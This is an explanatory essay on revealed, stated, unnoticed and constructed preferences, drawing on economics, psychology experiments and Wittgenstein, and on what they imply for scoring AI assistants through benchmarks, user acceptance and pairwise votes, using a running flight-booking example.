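# Evaluating AI assistants when users discover their preferences during use

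## What a choice is supposed to reveal, and how AI assistants are scored

AI assistants are programs that do tasks people request in ordinary language, such as looking for flights, drafting letters, and writing code. Most are now based on large language models. Evaluators must compare an assistant's work with some record of what the user wanted, usually the user's request, a list of requirements, the option the user picked, or a rating. But people often make a request before they know everything they care about, and learn some of the rest only when they see an option they dislike.

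Take a user who asks an assistant for a flight under $400 that arrives before noon. The assistant finds three.

| Option | Price | Journey |
|---|---|---|
| A | $290 | Overnight stop |
| B | $340 | Direct, leaves at 6:00 |
| C | $385 | Direct, leaves at 8:30 |

All three cost less than $400 and arrive before noon, so they meet the request. But when the user sees A, they say "not an overnight stop", although the request didn't rule one out. The offered set is the set of options an assistant shows the user to choose from. Here it is A, B and C.

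### Stated and revealed preference

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective evaluation of one thing relative to another, of the form "this person prefers X to Y". A stated preference is what a user says they want, in a request, an interview or a survey. "Under $400" and "not an overnight stop" are both stated preferences, although the user stated the first before seeing any flights and the second afterwards. A revealed preference is what an observer infers a person wants from the options they choose and reject. If the user had said nothing and booked B, an observer could still have inferred that they preferred B to both A and C.

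Neither kind of preference can be observed directly. As *Experimentally Revealed Stochastic Preferences for Multicomponent Choice Options* points out, the observer sees the choice and infers the preference. The paper uses "revealed" for any preference inferred this way, whether it existed beforehand or formed at the moment of choosing. The word has the same meaning here.

Economists use both statements and choices as evidence of preferences. Sugden (2022) explains in *Debiasing or regularisation?* that they use stated-preference surveys mostly for things that nobody buys in a market, such as a cleaner environment, a state of health, or a lower risk of accidents. Where people have already made relevant choices, economists can use those instead. Daniel McFadden, for example, forecast demand for the Bay Area Rapid Transit system before it was built from the trips people were already making.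 One advantage of a statement over a choice is that it can single out a feature. If a user silently books flight B over flight A, which is $50 cheaper but has an overnight stop, an observer has to guess what about A the user paid $50 to avoid. If the user says "Not an overnight stop," the observer knows which feature it was.

### The weak axiom

The idea that choices reveal preferences comes from an attempt to do without preferences altogether. Hands recounts in *The Road to Rationalization* that early theories of consumer choice explained purchases by the pleasure that goods give. By the 1930s economists had largely replaced quantities of pleasure with rankings, but the rankings were still in the consumer's head. In 1938 Paul Samuelson complained that even the most modern analysis showed "vestigial traces of the utility concept". He proposed to start again and define preference by choice,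 with no reference to mental states.

Economists adopted his method but mostly left the philosophy behind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the dominant view today is that preferences are mental, though some theorists still insist that they only summarize patterns of choice. The mental view is the one that matters for judging an assistant, because an evaluator who asks whether it served the user well is asking whether the user is better off. In *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, Rubinstein and Salant (2008) argue that judging whether people are better off, and not just predicting what they will do, requires knowing their mental preferences, and that there is no reason to assume in advance that choices reveal them.

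*Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* (Demuynck and Hjertstrand, 2019) states the rule of inference for a shopper. If she buys the bundle of goods x when she could have bought y, then x is "revealed preferred" to y. The observer uses prices to work out what she could have bought. If she buys x at prices p, she could have afforded every other bundle y with p·y ≤ p·x, so x is revealed preferred to each of them. When a user chooses from an explicit menu, the observer doesn't need prices, because whatever the user takes is revealed preferred to everything the user leaves.

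Samuelson added a consistency condition, the weak axiom of revealed preference. If a person chooses x from a set that also contains y, they must not choose y without also choosing x from any other set that contains both. Formally, C(S) is what the person chooses from the set S. If x and y are both in S and x is in C(S), then for every set T that contains x, if y is in C(T), so is x.

Two choices can be enough to rule out a single ranking. Suppose the assistant first shows only flights B and C, and the user takes C. Later it shows flights A, B and C, and the user takes B. The first choice puts C above B and the second puts B above C, so no single ranking of the three flights produces both.

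Choices that violate the axiom can be reasonable. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a visitor who can either stay at a friend's house for tea or go home stays for tea. On the next visit the friend offers tea or cocaine, and the visitor goes home. The visitor chose tea over going home the first time and going home over tea the second, which the axiom forbids, but the offer of cocaine gave the visitor new information about the house. The axiom tests whether one fixed ranking of the options, as the observer describes them, could have produced the choices.

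Testing for consistency also requires at least two choices. Economists have extended the test to chains of choices, and Afriat showed in 1967 exactly which finite records of purchases are consistent with a shopper who maximises some utility function. If a conversation with an assistant ends in one booking, an evaluator who infers a preference from it has to assume that the user's choices are consistent.

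### What the inference needs

If an observer sees the user take C and writes down "prefers C to B", that note is correct only if several things are true.

The user must have a ranking that covers both flights. Theorists call an ordering complete if, for every pair of options, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them. In daily life people get by with much less: someone choosing among five objects who knows which is best has no need to rank the other four. The trouble comes when the gap lies between the option taken and an option refused. If the user has never weighed a later departure against $45, and picks C, all that follows is that B did not strike them as better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates the two cases formally, as choosing an option at least as good as every other and choosing an option that no other beats. In a log of bookings they look identical.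 (For some features there may be no ranking at all until the choice itself.)

The ranking must also stay the same over time and across ways of presenting the same options. Sugden describes how welfare economics long assumed that preferences were complete, consistent, independent of context and revealed in choice. Stated-preference surveys were among the first studies to produce data on individuals detailed enough to contradict this. For example, respondents valued a thing differently when asked what they would pay for it than when asked what they would accept to give it up. Many economists at first blamed the surveys because the questions were hypothetical, but controlled experiments with real choices over familiar consumer goods found the same kinds of inconsistency. So evaluators cannot avoid the problem by relying on what users do instead of what they say. A change in ranking over time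 is not necessarily an error, though. A user whose noon meeting moves to the afternoon may sensibly stop paying for the early flight.

The user must also have noticed B. In *Revealed Attention*, Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012) point out that the standard theory implicitly assumes people consider everything available to them. In their example, someone who reads only the first page of search results picks the best item on that page, while the item they would have liked most is on the second. An observer who counts all the results as available wrongly concludes that the person prefers the item they picked to the one they would have liked most.

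Without some restriction on attention, a choice reveals nothing about preferences, because the person may have overlooked every other option. Masatlioglu and colleagues therefore add one mild assumption, that removing an option a person had not noticed does not change which options they notice. This is enough to infer some preferences. Suppose the user picks C from the list of three flights, but picks B when A is missing from the list. Removing A could have changed the choice only if the user had noticed A, so the user prefers C to A. The two choices don't show whether the user prefers B or C, because the user may have overlooked B the first time or C the second.

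The user must also see the options as the observer does. Rubinstein and Salant imagine an employer who receives two candidates' files in alphabetical order and picks candidate A. The observer infers a preference for A, but the employer never opened the files and simply likes to take the one on top. A user who always takes the first flight listed does the same. This habit can even satisfy the weak axiom if the order never changes. Rubinstein and Salant also describe a person who, through some fault in their "operating system", consistently picks what makes them least happy. That person's choices fit a consistent ranking, but it ranks the options in reverse order of how happy they make the person. Rubinstein and Salant recommend that analysts use the order of a list where it is on record, rather than treat the list as an unordered set.

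Finally, the observer has to know which options were available. Someone who sees a shopper leave with an orange cannot say what the shopper turned down for it. In consumer theory, prices and income determine what the shopper could have bought. An assistant's log records every flight the assistant displayed, but not a fourth flight that the user had open in another window, or the possibility of taking the train.

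### Four ways of scoring an assistant

Common scores for assistants differ in which of these kinds of evidence they use as the target. Travel planning is a popular test case, so several current evaluations closely resemble the flight example.

The most direct method is to check the result against the request. The evaluator turns the request into conditions and counts how many the result satisfies. The flight request has two conditions, price and arrival time, and A, B and C each satisfy both. *Behavior2Trip* (2026) describes a family of travel benchmarks of this type, in which an agent (an assistant that can take actions such as searching for flights) must produce a complete plan from a single explicit request. The target is the preference the user stated at the start.

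A rubric is a longer list of the same kind, which the evaluator writes in advance and which may include things the user never said. *Trip+* (2026) attaches a rubric to every turn of a conversation and hides it from the agent. Each rubric specifies the kind of response the agent should give, the hard constraints that apply, the relevant softer preferences from the user's profile, and the outside conditions that affect the plan. A constraint may apply at the fourth turn that did not apply at the first, but the evaluator decides all such changes beforehand.

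Other evaluations use a simulated user, a program, usually a language model, that plays the user. The designers give it preferences, withhold them from the agent, and score the agent on how well it meets them. In *UserBench* (2025), the preferences come from a pool of about a hundred, covering flights, hotels, apartments, car rentals and restaurants, and the simulated traveller only hints at them. For example, a traveller who wants direct flights will mention a packed schedule and a liking for short transit times, and the agent must infer the preference. *GroupTravelBench* (2026) has several simulated users planning a trip together. Each user's prompt contains a complete table of that user's preferences and a rule against volunteering any of them.

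*How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?* (2026) sets a more demanding target. The agent starts with the user's initial specification, a set of conditions such as "under $400, arrives before noon", and must submit a revised one. The revision should admit every itinerary the user would accept and exclude every one the user would refuse, including itineraries that never came up. In the flight example, a good revision would add "no overnight stop". To find such conditions, the agent may ask questions or show one or two itineraries and request feedback. A fixed hidden profile determines the simulated user's judgements, and a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, only puts them into words. Each reply may disclose at most one preference, and the system checks it against the profile before the agent sees it.

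These three designs build in the conditions that economists have to assume about real people. The user has a settled set of preferences, and the evaluator has a copy of them. *Beyond Itinerary Planning* (2025) is somewhat closer to real use. Its TravelBench takes queries and preferences from real people, leaves some of those preferences implicit so that the agent has to draw them out over several turns, and includes requests that nobody could fulfil.

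A company with real users can count what they accept instead of using hidden profiles. GitHub, for example, gives organisations that use its programming assistant, Copilot, figures on how many code suggestions it showed and how many the programmers accepted. By this measure, the flight assistant would earn credit if the user booked A, B or C, and perhaps more if they booked quickly. This kind of scoring targets revealed preferences, and what a choice reveals depends on the options offered. A user who picks B from three flights ranks it above the other two, but a programmer who accepts a lone suggestion ranks it only above rejecting it, which may mean typing the line by hand. *Behavior2Trip* requires the agent, rather than the evaluator, to infer a traveller's preferences from a record of their behaviour and plan a trip to match.

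The remaining method is to ask people to judge the answers. A rating, such as a thumbs-up or a mark out of five, is a stated preference about a finished answer or conversation. A pairwise vote is closer to a choice, because the voter is offered a set of two. On the public website that began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models side by side, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. The operators combine the votes of thousands of different people into a single ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired contests. It gives each model i a strength sᵢ and sets the probability that i beats j at exp(sᵢ) / (exp(sᵢ) + exp(sⱼ)). Two models of equal strength each win half the time, and a lead of about 1.1 in strength corresponds to winning three votes in four.

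## Four ways a preference can be missing before use

When the user in the flight example looks at option A and says "not an overnight stop", the objection could have several explanations. The user may have ruled out overnight stops before writing the request and not bothered to say so. Or they may never have thought about overnight stops until they saw one on the screen. The difference matters to an evaluator because an assistant can learn some preferences by asking and others only by showing the user something.

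### The four kinds and their tests

An unspoken preference is one the user already has and could state if asked, but has not stated. The test is an open question, such as "Does anything else matter to you about this flight?" If the user replies that they won't accept an overnight layover, that preference was unspoken. People leave out many such preferences because they seem too obvious to mention.

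An unnoticed preference is one the user would have at once if the relevant feature came to mind. Someone who has only flown short direct routes doesn't think of overnight stops, so an open question won't bring out their preference about them. The test is to name the feature, as in "Would you accept an overnight stop?" If the user immediately says no, the preference was unnoticed.

An undiscovered preference is a stable like or dislike that the user can learn about only by seeing or trying options. Suppose a user who has never caught a 6:00 flight is asked about early departures and sincerely says they don't mind them. They book the 6:00 flight, get up at three in the morning, and are too tired to be useful at their noon meeting. Asking about early departures did not reveal the preference because the user was wrong about what they would mind. An evaluator can test for an undiscovered preference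 by letting the user try the options and checking whether they form a lasting opinion.

A constructed preference has no settled content beforehand, and how the user is asked or shown options partly creates it. The value a user places on two and a half hours' extra sleep may be like this. A user choosing between flights B and C may take C, which implies that the later departure is worth at least the extra $45 to them. Asked what a later departure is worth, the same user may say $30, which implies B. To test for this, the evaluator asks for a choice in one case and a price in another, changes the order of the flights, lets people gain experience, and checks whether the answers converge. People have discovered something if they settle on the same answer whatever the procedure; otherwise, the procedure is supplying part of the answer.

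The order of the tests matters because each gives the user more information than the one before. After mentioning overnight stops, the evaluator can't find out whether an open question would have been enough to elicit the preference.

Naming a feature can also create an opinion on the spot. A user with no view on propeller aircraft may offer one because the question seems to require it, so a quick answer is good evidence of an unnoticed preference only if the user gives the same answer when the question is reworded. Varying the procedure with a single person is harder still, because they remember their first answer and try to stick to it. Evaluators usually have to randomly assign comparable people to different procedures and compare the groups. This can show that users in general construct the value they place on avoiding an early start, but not whether a particular user did.

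Some cases fit two kinds. A user asks an assistant for a letter of condolence to a colleague, and the draft includes a funny story about the colleague's father, which the user finds too familiar. The preference looks undiscovered, because an open question would not have uncovered it and the user would have said yes if asked about including a story. But the user might have found the story warm after first seeing a stiff, formal draft, which makes the preference look constructed. One letter from one user isn't enough evidence to tell the two apart, so an evaluator would show two groups of comparable users the same drafts in different orders, let them work through several letters, and see whether both groups end up leaving the stories out.

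Economists have a formal theory for the unnoticed kind. Standard decision theory can't represent it because it starts from a complete list of what could happen. Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø's *"Reverse Bayesianism"* (2013) lets the list grow. In its model, a person knows some actions and consequences, and a state of the world specifies which consequence each action would have. If there are two flights and each could arrive on time or late, there are 2² = 4 states. When the person learns that a flight can also lead to a night in an airport, there are 3² = 9.

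Under this theory, as awareness grows, the person still ranks gambles over the old consequences as before, and the relative probabilities of the old states don't change. If "both flights on time" was three times as likely as "both late", it still is. The person's earlier choices do not determine how bad or how likely a night in an airport will seem. An evaluator may therefore add "no overnight stop" to the user's other conditions without changing them, though real users may not fit the theory.

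### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Most of the evidence that people construct preferences comes from experiments in which two ways of asking gave different answers. The best known use gambles. Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* reviews nearly three decades of these experiments, beginning with his own work with Sarah Lichtenstein. In 1968 they found that people chose between gambles based mostly on the chances of winning and losing, but priced them based mostly on the amounts of money. This suggested that they could design two bets so that the same person would choose one but put a higher price on the other.

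In 1971, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed that people often choose one bet but put a higher price on another, which psychologists call a preference reversal. They later repeated the experiment on the floor of the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas. In a typical pair, the safer bet had an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The long shot had a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. A chip was worth 25 cents, and both bets paid nine chips on average. Each gambler first chose between the bets and later named the lowest price they would accept for each. They chose the two bets about equally often, but about 88% put a higher price on the long shot, including 87% of those who had chosen the safer bet.

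A person who sticks to such answers can lose money without playing either bet. Suppose someone prefers the safer bet but prices it at $3 and the long shot at $5, and will trade at those prices. Starting with the long shot, they swap it for the safer bet, sell that for $3, then buy the long shot back for $5. They end up with the same bet and $2 less. Lichtenstein and Slovic found that some people did stick to their answers and could be made to lose money this way.

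The principle that fails here is procedure invariance, which requires that a person's preferences not depend on the method used to elicit them. For a bet B with stated price c(B), it means that the person prefers B to a sum of money X exactly when c(B) is greater than X. Call the safer bet S and the long shot L, and write ~ for "is as good as" and ≻ for "is better than". If procedure invariance held, a reversal would give

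c(S) ~ S ≻ L ~ c(L), although c(L) > c(S).

The person would then prefer the smaller sum to the larger one. So either their preferences are circular or the two procedures measure different things.

Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman separated these explanations in 1990 by adding a sum of money, X, that lay between a person's prices for the two bets, and asking the person to choose between X and each bet. Someone who priced the long shot above X but chose X over it had overpriced the long shot. Reversals occurred at the usual rate of 40 to 50%. Only 10% of them involved circular preferences, and the other 90% were failures of procedure invariance. Overpricing of the long shot accounted for nearly two-thirds of all reversals.

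This probably happens because prices are in dollars, so naming one draws attention to the dollars on offer. When the researchers replaced cash prizes with prizes such as a week's cinema pass or dinner for two, reversals fell from 41% to 24%. Risk explains little of the effect, since reversals also occur when people choose between delayed payments. Offered $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years, 74% of participants chose the earlier payment, but 75% put a higher cash value on the later one.

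Another experiment found the same split in public decisions. Some participants chose between two road safety programmes, and 67% chose the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other participants saw the same programmes with one figure missing and filled in the number that would make the two equally attractive. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives.

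Slovic contrasts choosing and pricing with weighing. A pan balance compares two objects directly and a scale weighs them one at a time, but both put the objects in the same order. An observer who infers a revealed preference from a choice assumes the same kind of agreement between procedures. If pricing would have produced the opposite order, the choice is evidence about the person and the procedure together, and the choice alone can't separate the two. Declaring choices the true measure and prices the distorted one doesn't help, because "overpricing" means only that the two disagree in a certain direction. The weak axiom doesn't detect the problem either, because a person's choices can be consistent with one another, and so can their prices, even when the choices and prices disagree.

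In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott ran experiments openly designed to discredit the psychologists' results as applied to economics. They listed thirteen possible faults in the earlier studies, including that psychologists had run them, which might have made participants behave oddly. The reversals persisted even when Grether and Plott paid people according to their answers, controlled for the order of the questions and let participants say they were indifferent.

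### Coherent arbitrariness

Reversals show that two procedures can disagree, but there may still be a firm valuation underneath that one of them gets right. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec tested whether such a valuation exists. They showed 55 business students six products with an average retail price of about $70, without mentioning the prices. For each product, students wrote down whether they would buy it at a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then stated the most they would pay. Some answers led to real purchases, under rules that made it best for students to state their true maximum.

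The students' valuations rose with their social security numbers, even though such a number has no bearing on what a keyboard is worth. Students with numbers above the median gave valuations 57 to 107% higher than the rest. The average maximum prices at the two ends of the range were as follows.

| Product | Students with the lowest fifth of numbers | Students with the highest fifth |
|---|---|---|
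| Cordless trackball | $8.64 | $26.18 |
| Cordless keyboard | $16.09 | $55.64 |
| Average wine | $8.64 | $27.91 |
| Rare wine | $11.73 | $37.55 |
| Design book | $12.82 | $30.00 |
| Belgian chocolates | $9.55 | $20.64 |

The order of the products was much steadier. More than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above the trackball and the rare wine above the average one. Ariely and colleagues call this combination "coherent arbitrariness", meaning that people respond sensibly to differences between options but start from a level that could easily have been different.

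The remaining experiments used an unpleasant experience that people could sample first, to address the objection that the students might not have known what they were buying. In one, 132 people heard a 30-second high-pitched scream through headphones. Some then had to say whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, others for 50 cents, and the rest didn't get this question. All of them then named the smallest payment they would accept for hearing the sound again for 10, 30 or 60 seconds, nine times in total. Each time, the computer drew a random price, and if it was above the participant's price, the participant heard the sound and received the drawn amount.

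The 50-cent group asked for 59.6 cents on average and the 10-cent group for 39.8. Both groups asked for more when the sound was longer. The two groups' prices did not converge over nine rounds, although all participants could see the same range of prices and knew exactly what the noise was like.

The effect also held when the sounds were ten times as long, the payments were ten times as large, and the starting question used social security numbers. People with low numbers asked for $3.55 on average, and people with high numbers asked for $5.76. The order of the sounds also affected the prices people asked. People who priced a 300-second sound after a 100-second one wanted $5.56 for it, while people who priced it after a 600-second one wanted $3.65.

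The effect also persisted in a market experiment, where groups of six to eight people bid against each other for the chance to be paid to listen. Those who had first considered 10 cents asked for 67 cents on average for the 60-second sound, and those who had first considered a dollar asked for $2.11. Bids within each group moved closer together over time, but the gap between the low and high groups remained. An evaluator who watched only one group would have seen the bids converge and might have concluded that its members were discovering what the noise was worth to them. The evaluator would have needed to vary the procedure, by comparing groups with different starting points, to see that they were not.

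The starting number affected the price people put on the noise far more than how much they disliked it. People given high and low starting numbers ranked the noise similarly among other annoyances, such as missing a bus or finding that the milk had gone off. So people may often be constructing an exchange rate between money and the thing they dislike. In the flight example, the user could firmly dislike overnight stops, while the amount they would pay to avoid one depends on which fares they saw first. Their refusing A to save $50 would then be little evidence of whether they would refuse it to save $150.

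Even the direction of a preference can be unsettled. *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, reports three studies in which some people had no prior sense of whether an experience was good or bad, even after sampling it. The condolence letter could be such a case.

The size of these effects is less certain than the first experiments suggest. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* pools 2,601 results on anchoring, the pull of an earlier number on a later judgement. High and low anchors produced average answers about 0.8 of a standard deviation apart, a difference that remained large after corrections for unpublished results. But an earlier version, *50 Years of Anchoring*, lists random numbers, real incentives and knowledge of the subject among the conditions where effects were smaller or absent. The social security experiment used both random numbers and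 real incentives. In an accompanying experiment with 1,968 people, incentives did not make the effect smaller. In *Anchoring in Economics*, Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2020) review 53 studies of what people would pay or accept, and note that the later studies found weaker and less consistent effects than the early ones. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, defended the original result against a failed replication, and one of its writers repeats the experiment with his students every year. It seems safe to say that an irrelevant number can change what people will pay, but a threefold difference is probably near the top of the range.

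### The discovered preference hypothesis

Plott, whose experiments had failed to remove the reversals, later offered a different explanation of them, the discovered preference hypothesis, in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). As Sugden (2024) explains in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*, Plott holds that each person has coherent preferences that their decisions may not reveal at first. On his view, people facing an unfamiliar task, like the gamblers in Las Vegas, are prone to many kinds of bias. With enough practice and enough at stake, they arrive at "considered choices" that reflect stable preferences they had all along.

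Several experiments fit this account. Slovic reports that two teams finally eliminated preference reversals in markets that combined repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2019) collect other examples in *Preference Discovery*. One concerns the Allais paradox, a well-known pattern of choices between gambles that violates the standard theory of choice under risk. Repetition reduced it only when combined with feedback. The gap between what people will pay for a thing and what they demand to give it up also often shrinks with repeated trading.

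Other results fit Plott's hypothesis less well. Sugden and three colleagues tested it directly in the late 1990s and early 2000s, and found that violations of the standard theory often persisted after participants had practised the task repeatedly for real money, sometimes in markets. The noise experiments also fit it poorly, since the groups were as far apart after nine rounds and an auction as they had been before.

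If a market penalizes inconsistency, participants may learn to be consistent without learning what they like. Ariely and colleagues point out that a person who remembers their earlier choices and tries to match them will satisfy the axioms of revealed preference, even if the first choice was arbitrary. So preference reversals can disappear with practice even when people haven't discovered their preferences. Better evidence of discovery would be that people who began with different questions, prices or options ended up with the same preferences.

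Kahneman objected to the method behind the hypothesis, in which Plott used the rational model wherever it worked and psychology only for the exceptions. He compared this to a science of vision that studies only illusions and treats accurate sight as needing no explanation. People overestimate distances in fog, which shows that they use blur to judge distance even when they judge it correctly. Likewise, an account of how people come to have stable preferences should also explain why they sometimes fail to.

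Even if stable preferences exist, people may never find them. Delaney and colleagues begin with an author who avoided celeriac for years because she thought she would dislike it, then found that she liked it. To study this in a controlled setting, they assigned artificial tastes to 646 people online. In each of 10 or 20 rounds, participants spent a small budget on bread, which was always worth 65 points, and ten imaginary fruits. Each fruit had a fixed value between 50 and 80 points, but participants saw only a rough estimate of that value until they bought one unit. Not every fruit was on sale in every round. Participants were paid for their points at the end.

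People did reverse their choices as they learned, mostly in the early rounds, but then they stopped exploring. Among those with 20 rounds, about three-quarters tried nothing new in the last five, although only half had tried everything. About a third had tried every fruit they expected to be better than bread but had missed at least one that was better. Participants corrected their overestimates by trying those fruits, so the mistakes that remained were mostly underestimates of fruits they hadn't tried. By the last round, they undervalued these untried fruits by about 15 points on average.

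Because the experimenters assigned the tastes, the study can't show that people have real tastes they haven't yet discovered. It shows that if they do, an observer would see their choices become steady when they stop trying things, whether or not they have learned what they like. Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2025), in *A Theory of Preference Discovery*, derive the same result formally. In their model, choices eventually stabilise, but not necessarily at true preferences, because trying something new means giving up something else. Cooke (2017), in *Preference discovery and experimentation*, models the same trade-off for a person who learns how much they like a thing only by consuming it, and so has a reason to try things that look slightly worse.

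Trying options tests a person's preferences only if they also try the options they expect to dislike. A traveller who books the same airline every month may be loyal to it, or may have wrongly guessed ten years ago that its competitor was worse and never tried it.

Many researchers hold a position between Slovic's and Plott's, that people construct preferences when a type of product is new to them and that these preferences settle with experience. In Hoeffler and Ariely's *Constructing Stable Preferences* (1999), a first-time parent shopping for a pushchair doesn't know whether a heavy one is sturdy or just heavy, while a parent on a second child knows exactly what to avoid. Hoeffler and Ariely tested which kind of experience matters, again with unpleasant noises. Some of their 84 students only read descriptions of the sounds, others also heard them, and others chose between pairs. Preferences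 settled fastest among those whose choices involved real trade-offs, such as a louder noise for more pay.

That study measured how stable preferences became, but it was not designed to show whether another procedure would have led to the same preferences. Choosing a thing might also make people like it more, which would produce stability by itself. *Does choice change preferences* tested this with money lotteries in a large preregistered online experiment and found no support for it, though lotteries are very different from pushchairs.

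Itamar Simonson, who studies marketing, argues that stable preferences often underlie even constructed choices. In *Will I Like a "Medium" Pillow?* (2008), he accepts that the setting changes what people choose, but thinks researchers have paid too little attention to what he calls inherent preferences, which don't come from the setting and can lie dormant until a suitable product or experience brings them out. A shopper may take the medium pillow because it sits between the soft and the firm, though the same pillow might have been the firm one in a different range. How their neck feels in the morning doesn't depend on the range. If Simonson is right, a shopper can construct a choice in the shop and still discover at home a preference that the pillow meets or fails to meet.

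### What the dispute changes for an evaluator

The evaluator's job is fairly simple when a preference is unspoken or unnoticed. The user has an answer, or would have one if reminded, so the evaluator can check whether the assistant asked.

An undiscovered preference also gives evaluators a fixed target, though nobody knows it at the start. Suppose people who try both early and late flights end up disliking 6:00 departures, whichever they tried first. An evaluator can record that verdict and measure assistants against it. An assistant that relied on the user's "early is fine" and booked B did worse than one that warned them, even if the user happily accepted B. Finding the target is hard because participants have to try options they would normally skip, and a long record of bookings they were happy with can't replace those trials.

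A constructed preference may offer no such target. Suppose one assistant shows an $800 flight first and another starts with a $250 flight. The first assistant's users pay the extra $45 for flight C and the second's don't. Both groups are satisfied and later make similar choices to their first. Neither group had an earlier figure for what the extra sleep was worth, so the evaluator can't say which one overpaid or underpaid. The evaluator can still measure how much the choices change when only the order of the flights changes, and can score the parts that stay the same, such as whether users always prefer a direct flight to an overnight stop at the same price.

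In the correspondence that Sugden published, Kahneman argued that people who give conflicting answers often know which one they stand by. In his example, people are asked whether they would buy a ticket at a theatre after losing either the ticket they already had or the same amount in cash. People who first considered the lost ticket often said no, then said yes to the lost cash. People who took the questions in the other order said yes both times. Kahneman took this as a sign that they regarded the answer about cash as more truly their own. He admitted that the observation was informal, and that in other cases people confronted with their own contradiction had no idea which answer to keep. Sugden doubts that people have a "true self" that could decide such cases. An evaluator could still easily show users both of their answers and ask which they want to count. Some users will be unable to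 say, and there may be no single correct flight for them.

The other possibility is to judge how the assistant helped the user reach an answer. Slovic describes a proposal for surveys that ask people what a clean lake or a wetland is worth to them. Few people start with a figure, so its proponents wanted the survey to help respondents build one explicitly, by separating the different things they care about and weighing them one at a time. They said designers should work "not as archaeologists, carefully uncovering what is there, but as architects". An assistant could do the same for the user choosing between flights B and C by setting out the $45, the alarm time and the noon meeting before asking for a decision. An evaluator can check whether it did so without knowing which flight the user should have taken.

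## How a bad option brings a preference to light

A user who complains to an AI assistant about an overnight stop is making the same kind of complaint that Ludwig Wittgenstein described in his *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). Someone tells him to show the children a game. He teaches them to gamble with dice, and the other person says, "I didn't mean that sort of game." Wittgenstein asks whether the speaker must have thought of excluding dice when giving the order.

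### What the speaker meant

Wittgenstein clearly expects the answer to be no. The complaint seems fair, but it is puzzling why, since people who ask for a children's game rarely think about gambling first. The same puzzle arises when a user asks only for a flight under $400 that arrives before noon, then objects to flight A.

Wittgenstein disputes the idea that to mean an order is to run through everything that follows from it, which would explain how the speaker could have excluded dice already. In his example, a teacher tells a pupil to keep adding two, and after 1000 the pupil writes 1004. The teacher protests that he meant 1002. But did he also mean 1868 after 1866, 100036 after 100034, and so on without end? No one thinks of infinitely many numbers while giving an order, though it can feel as if the teacher's mind "flew ahead" and took every step in advance. In the *Brown Book*, which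 he dictated in the 1930s, Wittgenstein similarly asks whether a man who orders a brick must have thought at the time of the other orders with which his order contrasts.

A more modest answer depends on what the speaker would have said. Wittgenstein lets the teacher say he already knew 1002 should come next, provided he means something like "if you had asked me then, I would have answered 1002". He compares this to saying you would have jumped in after someone if they had fallen into the water. On this account, the speaker excluded dice in the sense that they would have said no if anyone had mentioned gambling, so they had the preference without noticing it. But people can sincerely believe they would have jumped in and be wrong, and a user who has just seen flight A may be equally wrong about what they would have said an hour earlier.

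Or perhaps the speaker had not excluded dice until complaining about them. Wittgenstein says that we don't know the boundaries of the word "game" because nobody has drawn any, though we can draw one for a special purpose. He adds that if someone else drew a sharp boundary, he could not accept it as the one he had always wanted to draw, because he had not wanted to draw one. The complaint about dice would then be a decision about where to draw the line, which is close to a constructed preference. If the children had first learned a card game with sweets as the stakes, the speaker might have accepted it, and then accepted dice too.

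The remaining answer is based on the purpose of the request. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller defended a similar view about statutes in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958), where he argued that we interpret a legal rule by looking for the objectives of the whole provision, not the standard meanings of its separate words. Someone who wants the children to play a game presumably wants them happily and harmlessly occupied, and gambling for money defeats that purpose. Likewise, someone who has to arrive before noon probably wants to be fit for whatever happens at noon. But purposes leave a lot open. For example, an overnight stop in a good hotel might serve a noon meeting better than a 6:00 departure.

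Whether the assistant is at fault depends on which of these answers is right. If the purpose of the request already ruled out flight A, or the user would obviously have refused it, an assistant that offers A without comment has made a mistake. If the user formed the preference only on seeing A, showing it helped them decide, and an evaluator has little reason to penalise the assistant.

### Asking users to criticise examples

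Designers of recommender systems, which are programs that help people find products they might want, have long used such complaints deliberately. In example critiquing, the program shows a few options and invites the user to say what is wrong with them. It then searches again with the new preference added. Users never have to answer questions about features they have no opinion on.

*Preference-based Search using Example-Critiquing with Suggestions* (Viappiani, Faltings and Pu, 2011) explains the method with the example of a student looking for housing. She asks for low rent but hasn't said that she also wants an unfurnished place less than ten minutes from the university. Option 4 is the best compromise for her.

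| Option | Rent (Swiss francs) | Type | Minutes to university | Furnished | Suggestion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | Room | 17 | Yes | Already shown |
| 2 | 500 | Room | 32 | Yes | 0.125 |
| 3 | 600 | Apartment | 14 | No | 0.451 |
| 4 | 600 | Studio | 5 | No | 0.494 |
| 5 | 650 | Apartment | 32 | No | 0 |
| 6 | 700 | Studio | 2 | Yes | 0.025 |
| 7 | 800 | Apartment | 7 | No | 0 |

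The program has to remember her complaints. Suppose it only looks for an option that is similar to the last one and fixes her latest complaint. It shows option 1, and she objects to the furniture. It shows option 3, and she says it is too far away. It shows option 7, she says it is too expensive, and it goes back to option 3. It can alternate between options 3 and 7 forever without showing her option 4. A program that remembers all her complaints reaches option 4 after the first two.

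Asking her directly can also go wrong. If the program begins by asking whether she wants a room, a studio or an apartment, she has no real answer. She may say "apartment" because apartments are usually unfurnished, and the program will then steer her towards option 3 or 7.

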